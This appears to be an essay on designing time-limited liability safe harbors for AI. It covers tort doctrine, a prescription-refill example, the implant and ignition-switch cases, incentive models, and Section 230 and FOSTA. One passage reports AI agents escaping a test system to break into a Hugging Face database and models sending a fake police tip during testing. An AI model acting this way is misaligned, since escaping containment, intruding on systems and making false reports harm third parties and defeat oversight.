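# Time-limited liability safe harbors for AI: designing them to produce evidence of harm and benefit

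## What a liability safe harbor is and how it differs from other legal protection

A liability safe harbor is a rule that shields a party from specified civil liability as long as it meets specified conditions. Civil liability is the obligation to pay someone for an injury, whether a court orders the payment or the parties settle. US law already protects websites, vaccine makers and nuclear plant operators from some civil liability, on very different terms. Since 2025, lawmakers have proposed similar protection for companies that build artificial intelligence, usually in return for audits or disclosure. How much an injured person loses under such a rule depends on what they could have claimed without it.

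### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

A hypothetical patient asks an online AI service to renew her blood-pressure drug, which can raise potassium to dangerous levels in people with failing kidneys. Her latest blood test shows that her kidneys are failing, but the service renews the prescription without checking the test. Two weeks later she is in the hospital, and her losses come to $200,000. Services of this kind already exist. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) describes a chatbot named Doctronic that began renewing prescriptions for Utah residents in January 2026, with human doctors reviewing every order in the first phase.

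Most injury suits rest on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. A company owes this care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract, as an essay in Lawfare on AI developers explains. The patient would have to prove that the refill company fell short of reasonable care and that this caused her injury. Common practice in the industry is relevant but does not settle the matter. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a tugboat breached its duty of care by sailing without a working radio receiver, although sailing without one was common. The court weighed the price of a radio against the value of the lost cargo. A refill company that skips a cheap check of blood tests could be negligent even if all its competitors skip it.

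The hard part of a negligence suit is proving breach, because AI development has few agreed standards against which a court could measure care. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, counts this gap among the main barriers to such suits. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability but wants courts to make breach easier to prove. If a model plainly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance, the case could go to a jury without further proof of carelessness. A model that renewed a prescription despite contrary evidence in the patient's own lab results might qualify.

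Under strict liability, a defendant is liable however careful it was. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* gives the classic settings as making consumer products and doing inherently dangerous work, such as using dynamite. If strict liability applied to AI prescribing, the patient would need to show only that the renewal caused her injury. The company would owe her the $200,000 even if it had tested its service for years. Ramakrishnan objects that negligence takes better account of the benefits a risky activity brings to outsiders. In the refill case, those outsiders would include patients who would otherwise have run out of medicine.

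In a product liability claim, the plaintiff must show that a commercially sold product had a manufacturing or design defect, or lacked a proper warning, and that this caused the injury. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, sees an advantage in examining the product itself, because AI developers' practices are often opaque. The patient could argue that a refill service with no step for reading lab results is defective by design. Lawyers usually class product liability as strict, but courts judging a design often weigh its risks against its benefits, much as they do in negligence cases.

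She would first have to establish that the service is a product. Many US courts have treated software as a service, or as a carrier of ideas, and kept it outside product liability law. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) describes a recent shift. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a chatbot's conversations with an underage user, a federal district court held in 2025 that the chatbot was a product so far as the claims arose from defects such as missing age checks, but dismissed the parts of the product claim that were based on what the chatbot had expressed. Under that distinction, the missing lab check looks like a design defect, but a false reassurance about the drug's safety may not. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states must write it into national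 law by December 2026, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026).

### Who can be sued, and for what share

At least three parties were involved in the renewal. A developer trained the underlying language model. A deployer, here the refill company, used the model to build a service and offered it to patients. A professional user, the physician whose name is on the prescription, relied on the service's output or approved the protocol it followed. Each can plausibly blame the others. The developer never marketed its model for prescribing, the deployer could not see how the model reached its answer, and the physician signed a prescription that a tested system had approved.

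The deployer is the easiest party to sue. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, considers a medical chatbot built on another firm's open model and finds the deployer's responsibility relatively clear but the upstream firm's unsettled. In *Garcia*, however, the court allowed product claims to proceed against Google on the theory that it had supplied a component, the model that allegedly underlay the chatbot. Arnold (2023), in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, warned that small firms close to the injury may be sued first although they can do less to prevent it, and that wealthy developers can use contracts to shift the cost onto them. He proposed joint and several liability, which would let the patient collect the full sum from any responsible party and leave the companies to divide it among themselves.

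The patient may also be partly at fault, for example if the service asked about recent kidney tests and she clicked past the question. By Haykel's count, four states and the District of Columbia bar a negligence claim entirely if the plaintiff is even one percent at fault. In 45 other states, a jury that put 10 percent of the blame on her would cut the award to $180,000. At 50 percent, she would get nothing in 10 of those states and $100,000 in the other 35. All of this assumes she knows an AI system was involved. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency, observed in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) that people harmed by AI may struggle to recognize that AI harmed them, let alone prove it.

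### Safe harbor, immunity and their relatives

Now suppose a safe harbor protects the refill company if it renews only listed drugs and reports every injury it learns of. If the company met those conditions, the patient's negligence claim against it fails. She can still try to show that it broke them, for instance by leaving earlier hospital stays out of its reports. She can also sue the company over anything the safe harbor does not cover, such as fraud if the rule does not mention it, and she can sue the physician or the developer unless the rule covers them too.

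Immunity bars a class of claims, with or without conditions. Under full immunity, which has no conditions, the patient's suit against the company would end at the outset however careless the company had been, and she would have to turn to her own insurance or to some unprotected party. A safe harbor can take the form of conditional immunity. The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill that Haykel describes, would give developers immunity for errors their systems make when used by licensed professionals, provided that the developers publish detailed documentation and avoid reckless or fraudulent conduct. If the company met those conditions, the patient would have to bring her claim against the physician instead.

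A damages cap allows the injured person to sue but limits how much the defendant has to pay. With a cap of $50,000, the patient could prove her entire case and still bear $150,000 of her $200,000 loss. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for US nuclear accidents in this way. Kierans and colleagues point out that such a cap does not limit the actual risk of harm.

Under a rebuttable presumption of due care, if the company shows that it met a recognized safety standard, the court assumes that it was careful until the patient produces evidence that it was not, such as logs showing that engineers knew about the missing lab check. She can still win in full, but her case costs more to prove. Presumptions can also favor the injured person. Haykel suggests presuming a developer liable once a plaintiff shows that the injury came from a departure from published reliability methods or industry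 best practice.

An affirmative defense is a set of facts that, if the defendant proves them, defeats a claim even when the plaintiff has proved her side. California's SB 813, in the 2025 version that Haykel examined, would give such a defense to AI developers certified by private auditing bodies. The patient could still sue, demand documents and contest whether the developer's certificate was valid on the day of her renewal. If it was valid, the defense, unlike a presumption, would defeat her claim even if she had good evidence of carelessness. The term overlaps with safe harbor because a company may invoke a safe harbor in court by pleading it as an affirmative defense.

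Regulatory forbearance is a regulator's promise not to enforce a rule or impose a penalty. It does not stop injured people from suing. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division will "forgo any enforcement action" over the AI prescription renewals the agreement permits, but anyone harmed keeps every legal remedy, including the right to sue the company.

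A regulatory sandbox is a supervised program in which companies try out a product under relaxed rules for a limited time, so that the regulator can learn from the trial. Her position would depend on which rules the sandbox relaxes. Utah's program offers only forbearance, so she would keep all her claims there, but she would have fewer under a sandbox whose statute also blocked lawsuits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the program, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it makes these agreements mainly to gather evidence.

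### A safe harbor built to produce evidence

A time-limited safe harbor of the evidence-producing kind joins relief from lawsuits to the sandbox's time limit and purpose. Stated exactly, it is protection from specified liability that is conditional, limited in time, and granted in order to learn something. The last requirement is the demanding one. A company could meet every safety condition for five years and leave lawmakers no wiser about whether patients were better or worse off for its service. Learning that takes six parts:

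- Eligibility rules fix the covered deployment, meaning the particular use of an AI system, by named parties for a named purpose, that the safe harbor protects. For the refill service that might be one company, one list of drugs and adult patients only.
- Reporting duties bring in adverse events (harms during or after use, whether or not the system caused them), near misses that could foreseeably have led to harm, and exposure, the amount of use by which one divides a count of harms to get a rate.
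- Comparison requires a group without the AI deployment, or comparison arm, to show what would have happened anyway.
- Compensation pays people like the patient, who have given up a lawsuit. It can be no-fault, so that she need not prove anyone negligent.
- Expiry comes through a sunset clause, which ends the protection on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. The clause also has to deal with injuries that surface after that date from renewals made before it.
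- A decision rule, fixed in advance, states which results will end, change or extend the protection.

The parts are of little use without each other. Suppose the service makes 40,000 renewals and 12 of the patients are hospitalized within a month, a rate of 3 per 10,000. That is better than doctors do if the rate among similar patients whose doctors renewed the same drugs is 5 per 10,000, and worse if it is 1. Neither comparison is informative if the company counted only the patients who complained. And if nobody specified beforehand what difference would matter, each side can interpret the figure as it likes when the sunset date arrives.

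### The state of the law in late 2026

Courts have settled little of this. The Congressional Research Service reported in August 2026 that the lawsuits it surveyed over health-related AI were mostly in early stages and had produced no findings on the merits. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays for the damage or how careful a developer must be. The main federal anti-hacking law requires intent, which is hard to show when software acted on its own. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported that the law professor Gabriel Weil sees a wider gap, in which an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, with nobody legally responsible.

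Most existing decisions concern companies' responsibility for what their own AI told the public. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a chatbot's wrong advice on fares. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defense that users can check for themselves (discussed in Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). Neither case required dividing blame between a deployer and a separate model developer, as the refill patient's case would.

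Meanwhile, the incidents have become harder to dismiss as chatbot mistakes. During a test, OpenAI agents escaped their test system and broke into a database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. On October 9, a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm.

The administration prefers to rely on liability to make AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate." *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he also ruled out a government "liability shield" for AI labs that month, calling it good business for them and bad for the American people. He objects to absolving the labs of responsibility, and this objection applies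 most strongly to unconditional immunity. A safe harbor that compensates injured people and expires on a fixed date would partly address it, though the company would still avoid some of the lawsuits Bessent relies on.

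## Does suspending liability teach us more than lawsuits do?

Bessent's objection treats liability as a way of making companies careful. Lawsuits also bring facts to light, so a legislature that suspends them gives up one source of information about harm in the hope of getting a better one. That exchange makes sense only if four things are true:

1. Nobody knows whether the deployment does more harm than good.
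2. Fear of lawsuits keeps companies from deploying something useful, or from being candid about what goes wrong.
3. Protection would yield information that is not otherwise available.
4. Lawmakers would act on the information once they had it.

These premises are connected. If fear of lawsuits keeps a service off the market, it has no users and there are no lawsuits to learn from, so almost anything a protected trial shows will be new. If companies would deploy the service anyway, injured people would sue, and the safe harbor has to give lawmakers more information than those lawsuits would have.

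### How much is really unknown

The open question about the prescription-refill service is how its patients fare compared with how they would have fared under ordinary care. Part of that is easy to find out. The company could run its software on old patient records and count how often it renews a drug that the lab results rule out. This test puts no patient at risk, so nobody needs protection from a lawsuit to run it. But the records can't show whether patients who would otherwise have run out of medicine stay healthier with the service, which can only be learned if patients use it.

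Companies also have some of the information that outsiders lack. Kierans and colleagues complain that outsiders cannot see how AI labs test their systems or manage risk, which makes safety claims hard to verify. Lawmakers can order companies to disclose what they already know. Arnold asked Congress for duties of this kind (to test, to monitor after release and to report harm) while leaving injured people free to sue. The first premise must therefore mean that the company does not know either and cannot find out without real users, which is a stronger claim than it is usually taken to make.

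### Whether fear of lawsuits holds back useful products

The best evidence that suspending liability can teach us more than lawsuits do comes from medical implants, which Galasso and Luo studied in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019). In the 1980s, Vitek led the US market for artificial jaw joints. The joints began to break apart and damage bone, and in June 1990 Vitek went bankrupt, facing a large number of lawsuits. Patients then filed 651 suits against DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but winning took ten years and more than $40 million, and each joint had contained about five cents' worth of its material. DuPont stopped selling to makers of permanent implants, and several other large suppliers did the same. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers and gave lawsuits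 as the main reason.

Galasso and Luo compared US patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose own failures could have explained a decline. Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends until 1990, after which implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. Weak demand is an unlikely explanation, because surgeons did not perform noticeably fewer implant procedures, and US firms' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which had better access to other suppliers.

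In Galasso and Luo's model, a supplier that expects to lose an extra dollar per unit to lawsuits raises its price by fifty cents. If the expected loss per unit exceeds the most any implant maker would pay, the supplier leaves the market. DuPont gave up almost no revenue by leaving, and its own polymer research did not suffer, but the implant makers were harmed.

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. It found that although suppliers "have very rarely been held liable," they had stopped supplying certain materials, partly because of litigation costs. The act frees a supplier from liability unless it also made or sold the implant, or delivered material that did not meet the agreed specifications. A patient can still sue the manufacturer. If the manufacturer cannot pay and the supplier belongs to the same corporate family, a court may treat the supplier as the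 manufacturer. Implant patenting recovered within four or five years, though Galasso and Luo call this evidence only suggestive. By then, implant makers had also looked for substitute materials and promised to cover their suppliers' legal losses.

The parallel with AI is real but limited. A model developer that earns a few cents per renewal from a small refill company, and is far wealthier than that company, is in roughly DuPont's position. Galasso and Luo name artificial intelligence as a field where the problem could recur. But in 1998 Congress protected suppliers that had no hand in designing the product and left the designer liable. That precedent supports protecting some model developers, but it offers little support for protecting the refill company. The case is also weaker for a model developer than for a polymer maker, because a model's training shapes what the finished service tells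 patients.

Outside the implant case, most of the evidence links greater liability to more innovation. Galasso and Luo cite a study of large US firms in the 1980s in which those with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. They had also found in earlier work that medical-device patenting fell in states that had reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. A plausible reason is that liability creates a market for safer designs.

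Lawsuits slow companies down, but only in the product category under dispute. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. During mass litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, a defendant became about 40 percent less likely to seek approval for a new product in the disputed category. Rivals in that category slowed by about half as much. The defendants' other product lines showed no decline, patenting did not fall, and new products returned to their earlier pace from around the second year after the litigation ended. Galasso and Luo conclude that US product liability does not, in general, substantially discourage investment in innovation.

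Defenders of safe harbors can fairly answer that AI is a special case. In the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi reviews the evidence and concludes that courts are especially hard on new products with uncertain risks. Galasso and Luo describe an experiment of his in which judges preferred older products with familiar hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. AI prescribing is new, and its risks are uncertain. But Utah's refill chatbot began work even though its patients keep every right to sue, and driverless-car companies have gathered years of crash data without immunity. Anyone who claims that liability is blocking a particular deployment should have to provide evidence specific to that deployment, such as an insurer's refusal or a supplier's contract terms.

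The claim about candor has better support. Lawyers advise companies to think hard before redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because the plaintiff may present the new design as proof that the old one was defective. Galasso and Luo suspect that this is why new devices appeared only after the litigation ended. They also studied reports of device problems submitted to the Food and Drug Administration. Between 1999 and 2019, the agency received 5.8 million reports through a channel that it kept closed to the public until a news organization exposed it in 2019. Reports in the public database were associated with more lawsuits, but reports in the closed channel were not. A company that expects each public report to attract lawyers has a reason to report as little as it can, though Galasso and Luo saw no sign that firms used the closed channel to hide serious injuries. If this is the concern,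 lawmakers could restrict how plaintiffs use the reports without changing liability for the injuries.

### What lawsuits bring to light

A plaintiff whose case survives the opening motions can use discovery to demand internal emails, test results and design records, and to question employees under oath. Regulators often work from what the company chooses to submit. Wagner (2006) argues in *When All Else Fails* that litigation is sometimes the only way to make a product safer when manufacturers conceal what they know.

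The General Motors ignition switch case shows both the strength of this process and its main weakness. Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, died when her Chevrolet stalled on a Georgia highway. *Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2024) recounts how her parents' lawsuit uncovered a defective switch and revealed that people inside the company had long known of the defect, and that newer cars already had a different part. The Meltons' lawyers found that last fact because they had a reason to look, and a company would be unlikely to volunteer it on an incident form.

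In 2011 a state court entered a protective order, agreed to by both sides, that barred the parents from sharing what they had found, and the public did not learn of it. General Motors recalled about 2.6 million vehicles in 2014, and investigators eventually linked the switch to 124 deaths. A former chief counsel of the federal road-safety agency said that with the evidence "we could have acted sooner."

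Such orders are routine. Engstrom and colleagues analyzed 2.2 million federal cases from 2005 to 2014 and estimate that judges granted between 95 and 97 percent of joint requests. More than half of the judges who had considered at least 25 such requests had never refused one. Litigants also seldom oppose requests to seal documents already in the court's files, and judges almost always grant them, according to a Stanford Law School policy brief (2026) based on more than two million cases. Reuters, in *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019), examined 115 of the largest product-defect litigations of the previous 20 years and found that judges had sealed health or safety evidence in roughly half of them. Levine (2019), a Reuters journalist, told Congress that those cases covered nearly a quarter of a million claims of death and injury. Because nearly all such cases end before trial,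 the evidence can stay hidden indefinitely.

Lawsuits also come late. Vitek's joint won approval in 1983, and Vitek went bankrupt seven years later. If a dispute over the refill service took as long, the company running it would probably have replaced the underlying model several times before anyone reached a finding about the first one.

The deepest limitation of lawsuits is that they begin with an injury. Patients who stayed healthy because a renewal came through on time do not sue, and courts do not count the renewals that went well. Galasso and Luo faced this problem when they tried to find out whether litigation had made devices safer. After decades of lawsuits and compulsory reporting, they had millions of problem reports but no figures for how often doctors used each device, so they could not calculate an injury rate. They used the share of reports that involved injury or death instead.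 That share fell for devices introduced during and after litigation, which is encouraging, but it would also fall if minor complaints grew faster than serious ones.

Liability can even reward ignorance. A company that never studies long-term effects has no damaging study in its files for a plaintiff to find.

Lawsuits are good at exposing what a company knew and hid, but poor at measuring how often its products cause harm or how much they help. A safe harbor that required companies to count injuries and use would measure injury rates well, but it could easily miss concealment because the companies would fill in the forms themselves. Lawmakers who suspend liability would need to replace discovery with something similar, such as an inspector who can demand internal documents and question staff. They should first consider a simpler reform, which is to allow the lawsuits and stop judges from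 keeping safety evidence secret.

Offering companies legal protection in exchange for information may be faster than ordering them to supply it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a traditional regulator could adapt fast enough. He proposes that developers volunteer for private certification in return for protection from suits over customers' misuse of their models. A company that volunteers may cooperate more willingly than one under orders. But the companies with the most to hide can decline, and those are the companies on which discovery in a lawsuit works best.

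### What protection does to care

The economist Steven Shavell's standard model of accidents shows what the public could lose. A firm spends *x* on care. The chance of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as care rises, and an accident does harm *h*. A firm that must pay for the harm chooses *x* to minimize

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*,

which is also the total cost to society. It keeps adding care until the last dollar spent prevents just one dollar of expected harm. An immune firm minimizes *x* alone, and the answer is zero.

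Suppose each injury from the refill service costs $200,000, as in the patient's case, and the company has three options. The figures are invented.

| Level of care | Cost of care a year | Expected injuries a year | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check of lab results | $0 | 10 | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Automatic check | $0.4 million | 3 | $0.6 million | $1.0 million |
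| Automatic check and pharmacist review | $1.2 million | 1 | $0.2 million | $1.4 million |

A liable company picks the automatic check because its total, $1.0 million, is the lowest. An immune company skips the check and saves $400,000, but its patients suffer an extra $1.4 million of harm.

In practice, companies don't pay for all the harm they cause, because many injured people never learn that an AI system was involved and others cannot prove their case. If the company expects to pay for only a fraction *q* of the harm, its expected cost in millions of dollars is 2.0*q* without the automatic check and 0.4 + 0.6*q* with it, so the check is worth buying only when *q* is above roughly 0.29. Below that level, the company skips the check whether or not it has immunity. Suspending liability therefore reduces care little further in fields where suits rarely succeed.

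Market forces and regulation may also keep a company careful. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that where both are strong, product liability is often not worth its cost. They estimate that getting one dollar to a victim takes, on average, more than a dollar in legal expenses. Their argument applies poorly to the refill service, because patients cannot see whether the software reads their lab results and so cannot switch to a company that checks, and any regulator would be new to the job.

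Making the automatic check a condition of protection would lead the company to buy it, since losing the safe harbor would expose it to $2.0 million of claims. But conditions can only cover precautions that somebody has already thought of. An immune company has no financial reason to look for better ones, while a liable company gains from every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

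Reduced care also makes the evidence misleading. If protection leads the company to drop the check, lawmakers will observe ten injuries a year and may end a service that would have caused three under ordinary liability. The trial can also make the service look safer than it will be, because a company that wants its protection renewed may pay for the pharmacist during the trial and let her go afterward. In both cases, lawmakers learn how the service performs under the incentives of the protected period, which may differ from those that follow.

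### What the information is worth

Whether all this is worth doing depends on how likely a trial is to expose a bad system. Take a deployment that is worth +100 a year to society with probability 0.6 and −200 with probability 0.4, in whatever units one likes. Approving it untested has an expected value of

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20,

so lawmakers with no further information should refuse, and get zero.

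Now let them run a trial first. Assume that a good system always passes and that the trial catches a bad one with probability *s*. The expected value of each later year is

60 − 80(1 − *s*).

This is positive only if *s* exceeds 0.25. A trial that catches half of the bad systems is worth 20 a year, one that catches 80 percent is worth 44, and a perfect one is worth 60. These figures do not subtract the trial's expenses and harms, including injuries to the people in it.

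The threshold depends on these assumptions. If one good system in five fails the trial by bad luck, the trial must catch more than 40 percent of bad systems to be worth anything. Protection might instead change who applies. A company that privately suspects its system is dangerous would hesitate to deploy it under full liability but has less to fear under a safe harbor. If that lowers the share of good systems from 60 to 50 percent, the expected value becomes 50 − 100(1 − *s*), and the trial must catch more than half of the bad ones.

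Comparing the safe harbor with zero is right only if nobody would have deployed without protection. Suppose the company would have deployed anyway, and lawsuits, recalls and its own studies would have caught half of the bad systems. Ordinary liability is then worth 20 a year, so a safe harbor that catches 80 percent adds 24, not the 44 in the first calculation. As long as both routes catch more than a quarter of bad systems, the gain is 80 times the difference between their catch rates. If the rates are equal, the safe harbor adds nothing, and injured people have still given up their claims.

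A trial can stop a bad system sooner than litigation would, and with less harm. Suppose the system does 200 units of harm a year at full scale. If it runs for seven years before litigation stops it, it does 1,400 units. If a trial holds it to a tenth of full scale and stops it after two years, it does 40. But that advantage comes from the limits on size and duration, which a legislature could impose without changing liability. Suspending liability is justified only if companies would refuse a small, closely watched trial while they could still be sued. Whether they would refuse depends on how much they fear lawsuits, and the evidence on that is weakest for deployers.

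### Whether lawmakers would act

A trial that exposes a bad system is useless if the system stays in service. Suppose the trial catches 80 percent of bad systems, but lawmakers end the protected deployment in only 30 percent of those cases. The effective catch rate is then 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, just under the threshold of 0.25, so running the trial is slightly worse than not running it.

Both the FDA and Congress have been slow to act. The FDA advised Vitek to warn surgeons against further jaw implants in January 1990. It moved such devices into its highest risk class in 1993 but did not call for full approval applications from their makers until 1998. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favors tort suits, cites medical researchers who found that the FDA often acts on drug labels several years after the evidence appears. Congress took about as long to address the shortage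 of implant materials. Senators filibustered liability bills in 1992 and 1994, President Clinton vetoed another in 1996, and the narrow act on suppliers passed in 1998. Congress relied on testimony and industry surveys for that act, and Galasso and Luo's estimate of the lost inventions came some twenty years later.

The fight over protective orders, which keep evidence in lawsuits secret, suggests that reform stalls when nobody has data. From the 1980s on, reformers asked for tighter limits on these orders, and opponents replied that they had seen no proof of a problem. In 2009 a judge speaking for the federal judiciary told a House subcommittee that he wanted evidence that courts were failing to follow the existing rule. The reformers had none, according to Engstrom and colleagues, and the rule did not change.

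Missing evidence thus helped whoever was content with the existing arrangement. A company protected by a safe harbor that continues until lawmakers vote to end it likewise gains from a trial that shows nothing. If the protection instead expires unless lawmakers vote to renew it, the company needs good data at least as much as they do.

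## Section 230: protection with no reporting duty and no end date

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the clearest American case of protection that continues until lawmakers vote to end it. It shields websites and other online services from most civil liability for what their users post. Senators of both parties now want to repeal it, while its defenders credit it with making the modern internet possible. Neither side has good figures for how much harm the law has allowed or how much of the internet would have existed without it.

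### What the law protects

Congress passed Section 230 in response to two conflicting court decisions about online forums, as Arnold & Porter's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (2022) recounts. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge treated CompuServe as a distributor, like a bookstore, which is liable for a defamatory statement only if it knew or should have known about it. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated Prodigy as a publisher, like a newspaper, which is liable even if it didn't know about the statement. Prodigy's efforts to keep its message boards clean counted against it. The Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts* describes the screening software it used and the "Board Leaders" who removed offending messages. A service that moderated its boards therefore ran a greater legal risk than one that let everything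 through.

The core of Section 230 is subsection (c). Paragraph (c)(1) bars courts from treating an online service or its users as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Paragraph (c)(2)(A) protects a service that removes material in good faith because it considers the material obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable." Paragraph (c)(2)(B) also protects anyone who supplies tools for filtering such material.

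The definitions in subsection (f) determine who gets this protection. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing a piece of information counts as its provider and is not protected for it. A newspaper can therefore be liable for an article on its website but not for readers' comments below it. Under the exceptions in subsection (e), Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions, intellectual property claims, certain communications-privacy claims or, since 2018, certain claims over sex trafficking.

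Section 230 protects a very wide range of services. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), courts have applied the law to Google, Facebook, Amazon and Craigslist, and the definition also covers libraries and employers that provide computer access.

### How *Zeran* widened it

In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts with jokes about the attack. The user told buyers to call "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with the ad. Zeran phoned AOL the same day, and AOL said it would remove the message, but similar ones kept appearing. By April 30 he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued AOL for taking too long to remove the messages and for failing to screen out new ones.

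Zeran pointed out that Section 230 mentions only publishers. He argued that AOL was a distributor that knew about the messages because he had told it. Writing for a federal appeals court in *Zeran v. America Online*, Wilkinson (1997) rejected this argument, reasoning that defamation law treats a distributor as one kind of publisher. Wilkinson also objected that a service that became liable once notified would have to investigate every complaint, and would tend to remove whatever anybody complained about because it could be liable for leaving a message up but not for taking it down.

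FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* argues that the court misread the text and history of a law that Congress wrote to encourage screening. But the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1998, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc* lists several federal courts that followed the ruling. Some judges have since had doubts. In 2019 Judge Robert Katzmann wrote that the immunity now covered activities "undreamt of in 1996," and in 2020 Justice Clarence Thomas contrasted the modest protection in the text with the broader protection courts had read into it.

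*Zeran* also shows that dismissing a case early can leave disputed facts unresolved. AOL and Zeran disagreed about when AOL had removed the first message. The court assumed that Zeran's account was true and ruled against him anyway, so it never had to determine whose account was correct.

### What Congress left out

Section 230 has almost none of the six parts that an evidence-producing safe harbor needs. It does not limit protection to a particular use or kind of service, and (c)(1) has no conditions. Subsection (c)(2)(A) requires good faith, but services can often avoid that requirement because courts have let them invoke (c)(1) for removing posts as well as for leaving them up. In 1998 Congress added a duty to tell customers about parental controls but did not make (c)(1) depend on it. People in Zeran's position get no compensation unless they can find and sue whoever wrote the post.

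Section 230 does not require companies to report complaints, removals or injuries. The law has no expiry date, and Congress never stated what result would count as success or failure. Congress did write in the statute that online services had "flourished, to the benefit of all Americans" with little regulation. This finding described the internet before Section 230, and Congress provided no way to check whether it still held afterward.

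### What thirty years taught

The evidence for and against Section 230 consists mostly of examples. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Section 230 Of The Federal Communications Decency Act Of 1996* (2026) notes that people have hailed the law for allowing search engines and social media to flourish, but faults it for insulating platforms in cases that shock the conscience. Both points can be true, and a legislator can't tell from them whether the law has done more good than harm.

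Working that out would require a count of harms, a measure of exposure and a comparison group. The companies have much of the data for the first two, such as how many people complained about a post, how many saw it and how long it stayed up. No law required them to publish these records in exchange for protection, and because courts dismissed cases early, few plaintiffs could demand them.

The comparison arm is harder to construct, because Congress protected every American service at once. Comparing with earlier years is not useful, because the internet has changed too much since the court decided *Zeran*, when about 40 million people worldwide used it. Comparing countries is only a little better. Many countries make a host liable once it knows about unlawful material, but they also differ from the United States in free-speech law and access to investment, and their residents use American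 platforms that grew up under Section 230.

### The 2018 exception and its review

Congress had another chance to learn about Section 230's effects when it narrowed the law through the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which took effect on April 11, 2018. FOSTA stopped Section 230 from blocking certain civil claims and state prosecutions over sex trafficking. It also created a federal crime of running an online platform with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, with heavier penalties for aggravated cases. Congress also ordered a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs.

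The review, GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), found very little use of the new crime. Prosecutors had brought one case under the aggravated provision, in June 2020, against the operator of a site that Filter's *Federal Watchdog* identifies as CityXGuide.com. No court had ordered restitution. One person had sued for damages under the provision, but a court dismissed the suit. Justice Department officials said prosecutors had rarely used the provision because the law was fairly new and older statutes already worked well. From 2014 through 2020, prosecutors brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who controlled platforms in this market, mostly under racketeering and money-laundering laws.

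These numbers show that prosecutors and victims rarely used one provision, but not whether FOSTA reduced trafficking, because platforms may have changed their behavior to avoid being sued or prosecuted. Congress asked GAO to report on restitution and civil damages in aggravated cases, but not on the number of victims or what happened to lawful websites.

GAO did look at the wider market. On April 6, five days before FOSTA took effect, federal authorities had seized Backpage.com, the largest site for buying and selling commercial sex. Afterward, many platforms moved overseas and the market split among smaller sites. GAO concluded that nobody could attribute these changes specifically to the seizure or to FOSTA. The FBI reported that finding victims and offenders had become much harder after the seizure, largely because Backpage had generally answered its legal requests and foreign sites might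 not. FOSTA may have added to this difficulty by keeping other sites abroad, but the data cannot separate its effect from that of the seizure.

Court records would not have settled the matter either, because the number of prosecutions is a poor measure of the amount of trafficking. Federal sex-trafficking cases had been falling since 2015, and the Human Trafficking Institute, which collects the data, attributed this largely to prosecutors bringing fewer cases.

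Some lawmakers later tried to fill the gap. *Section 230 Legislation Tracker* (Vinals Musquera, Hickey and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a December 2024 bill that would have required the health department to study FOSTA's effects on sex workers, including the loss of sites they had used to screen clients. It would also have required the attorney general to study the effects on trafficking investigations. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Even if it had passed, researchers would have been trying to reconstruct conditions from almost seven years earlier.

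### The case for unconditional protection

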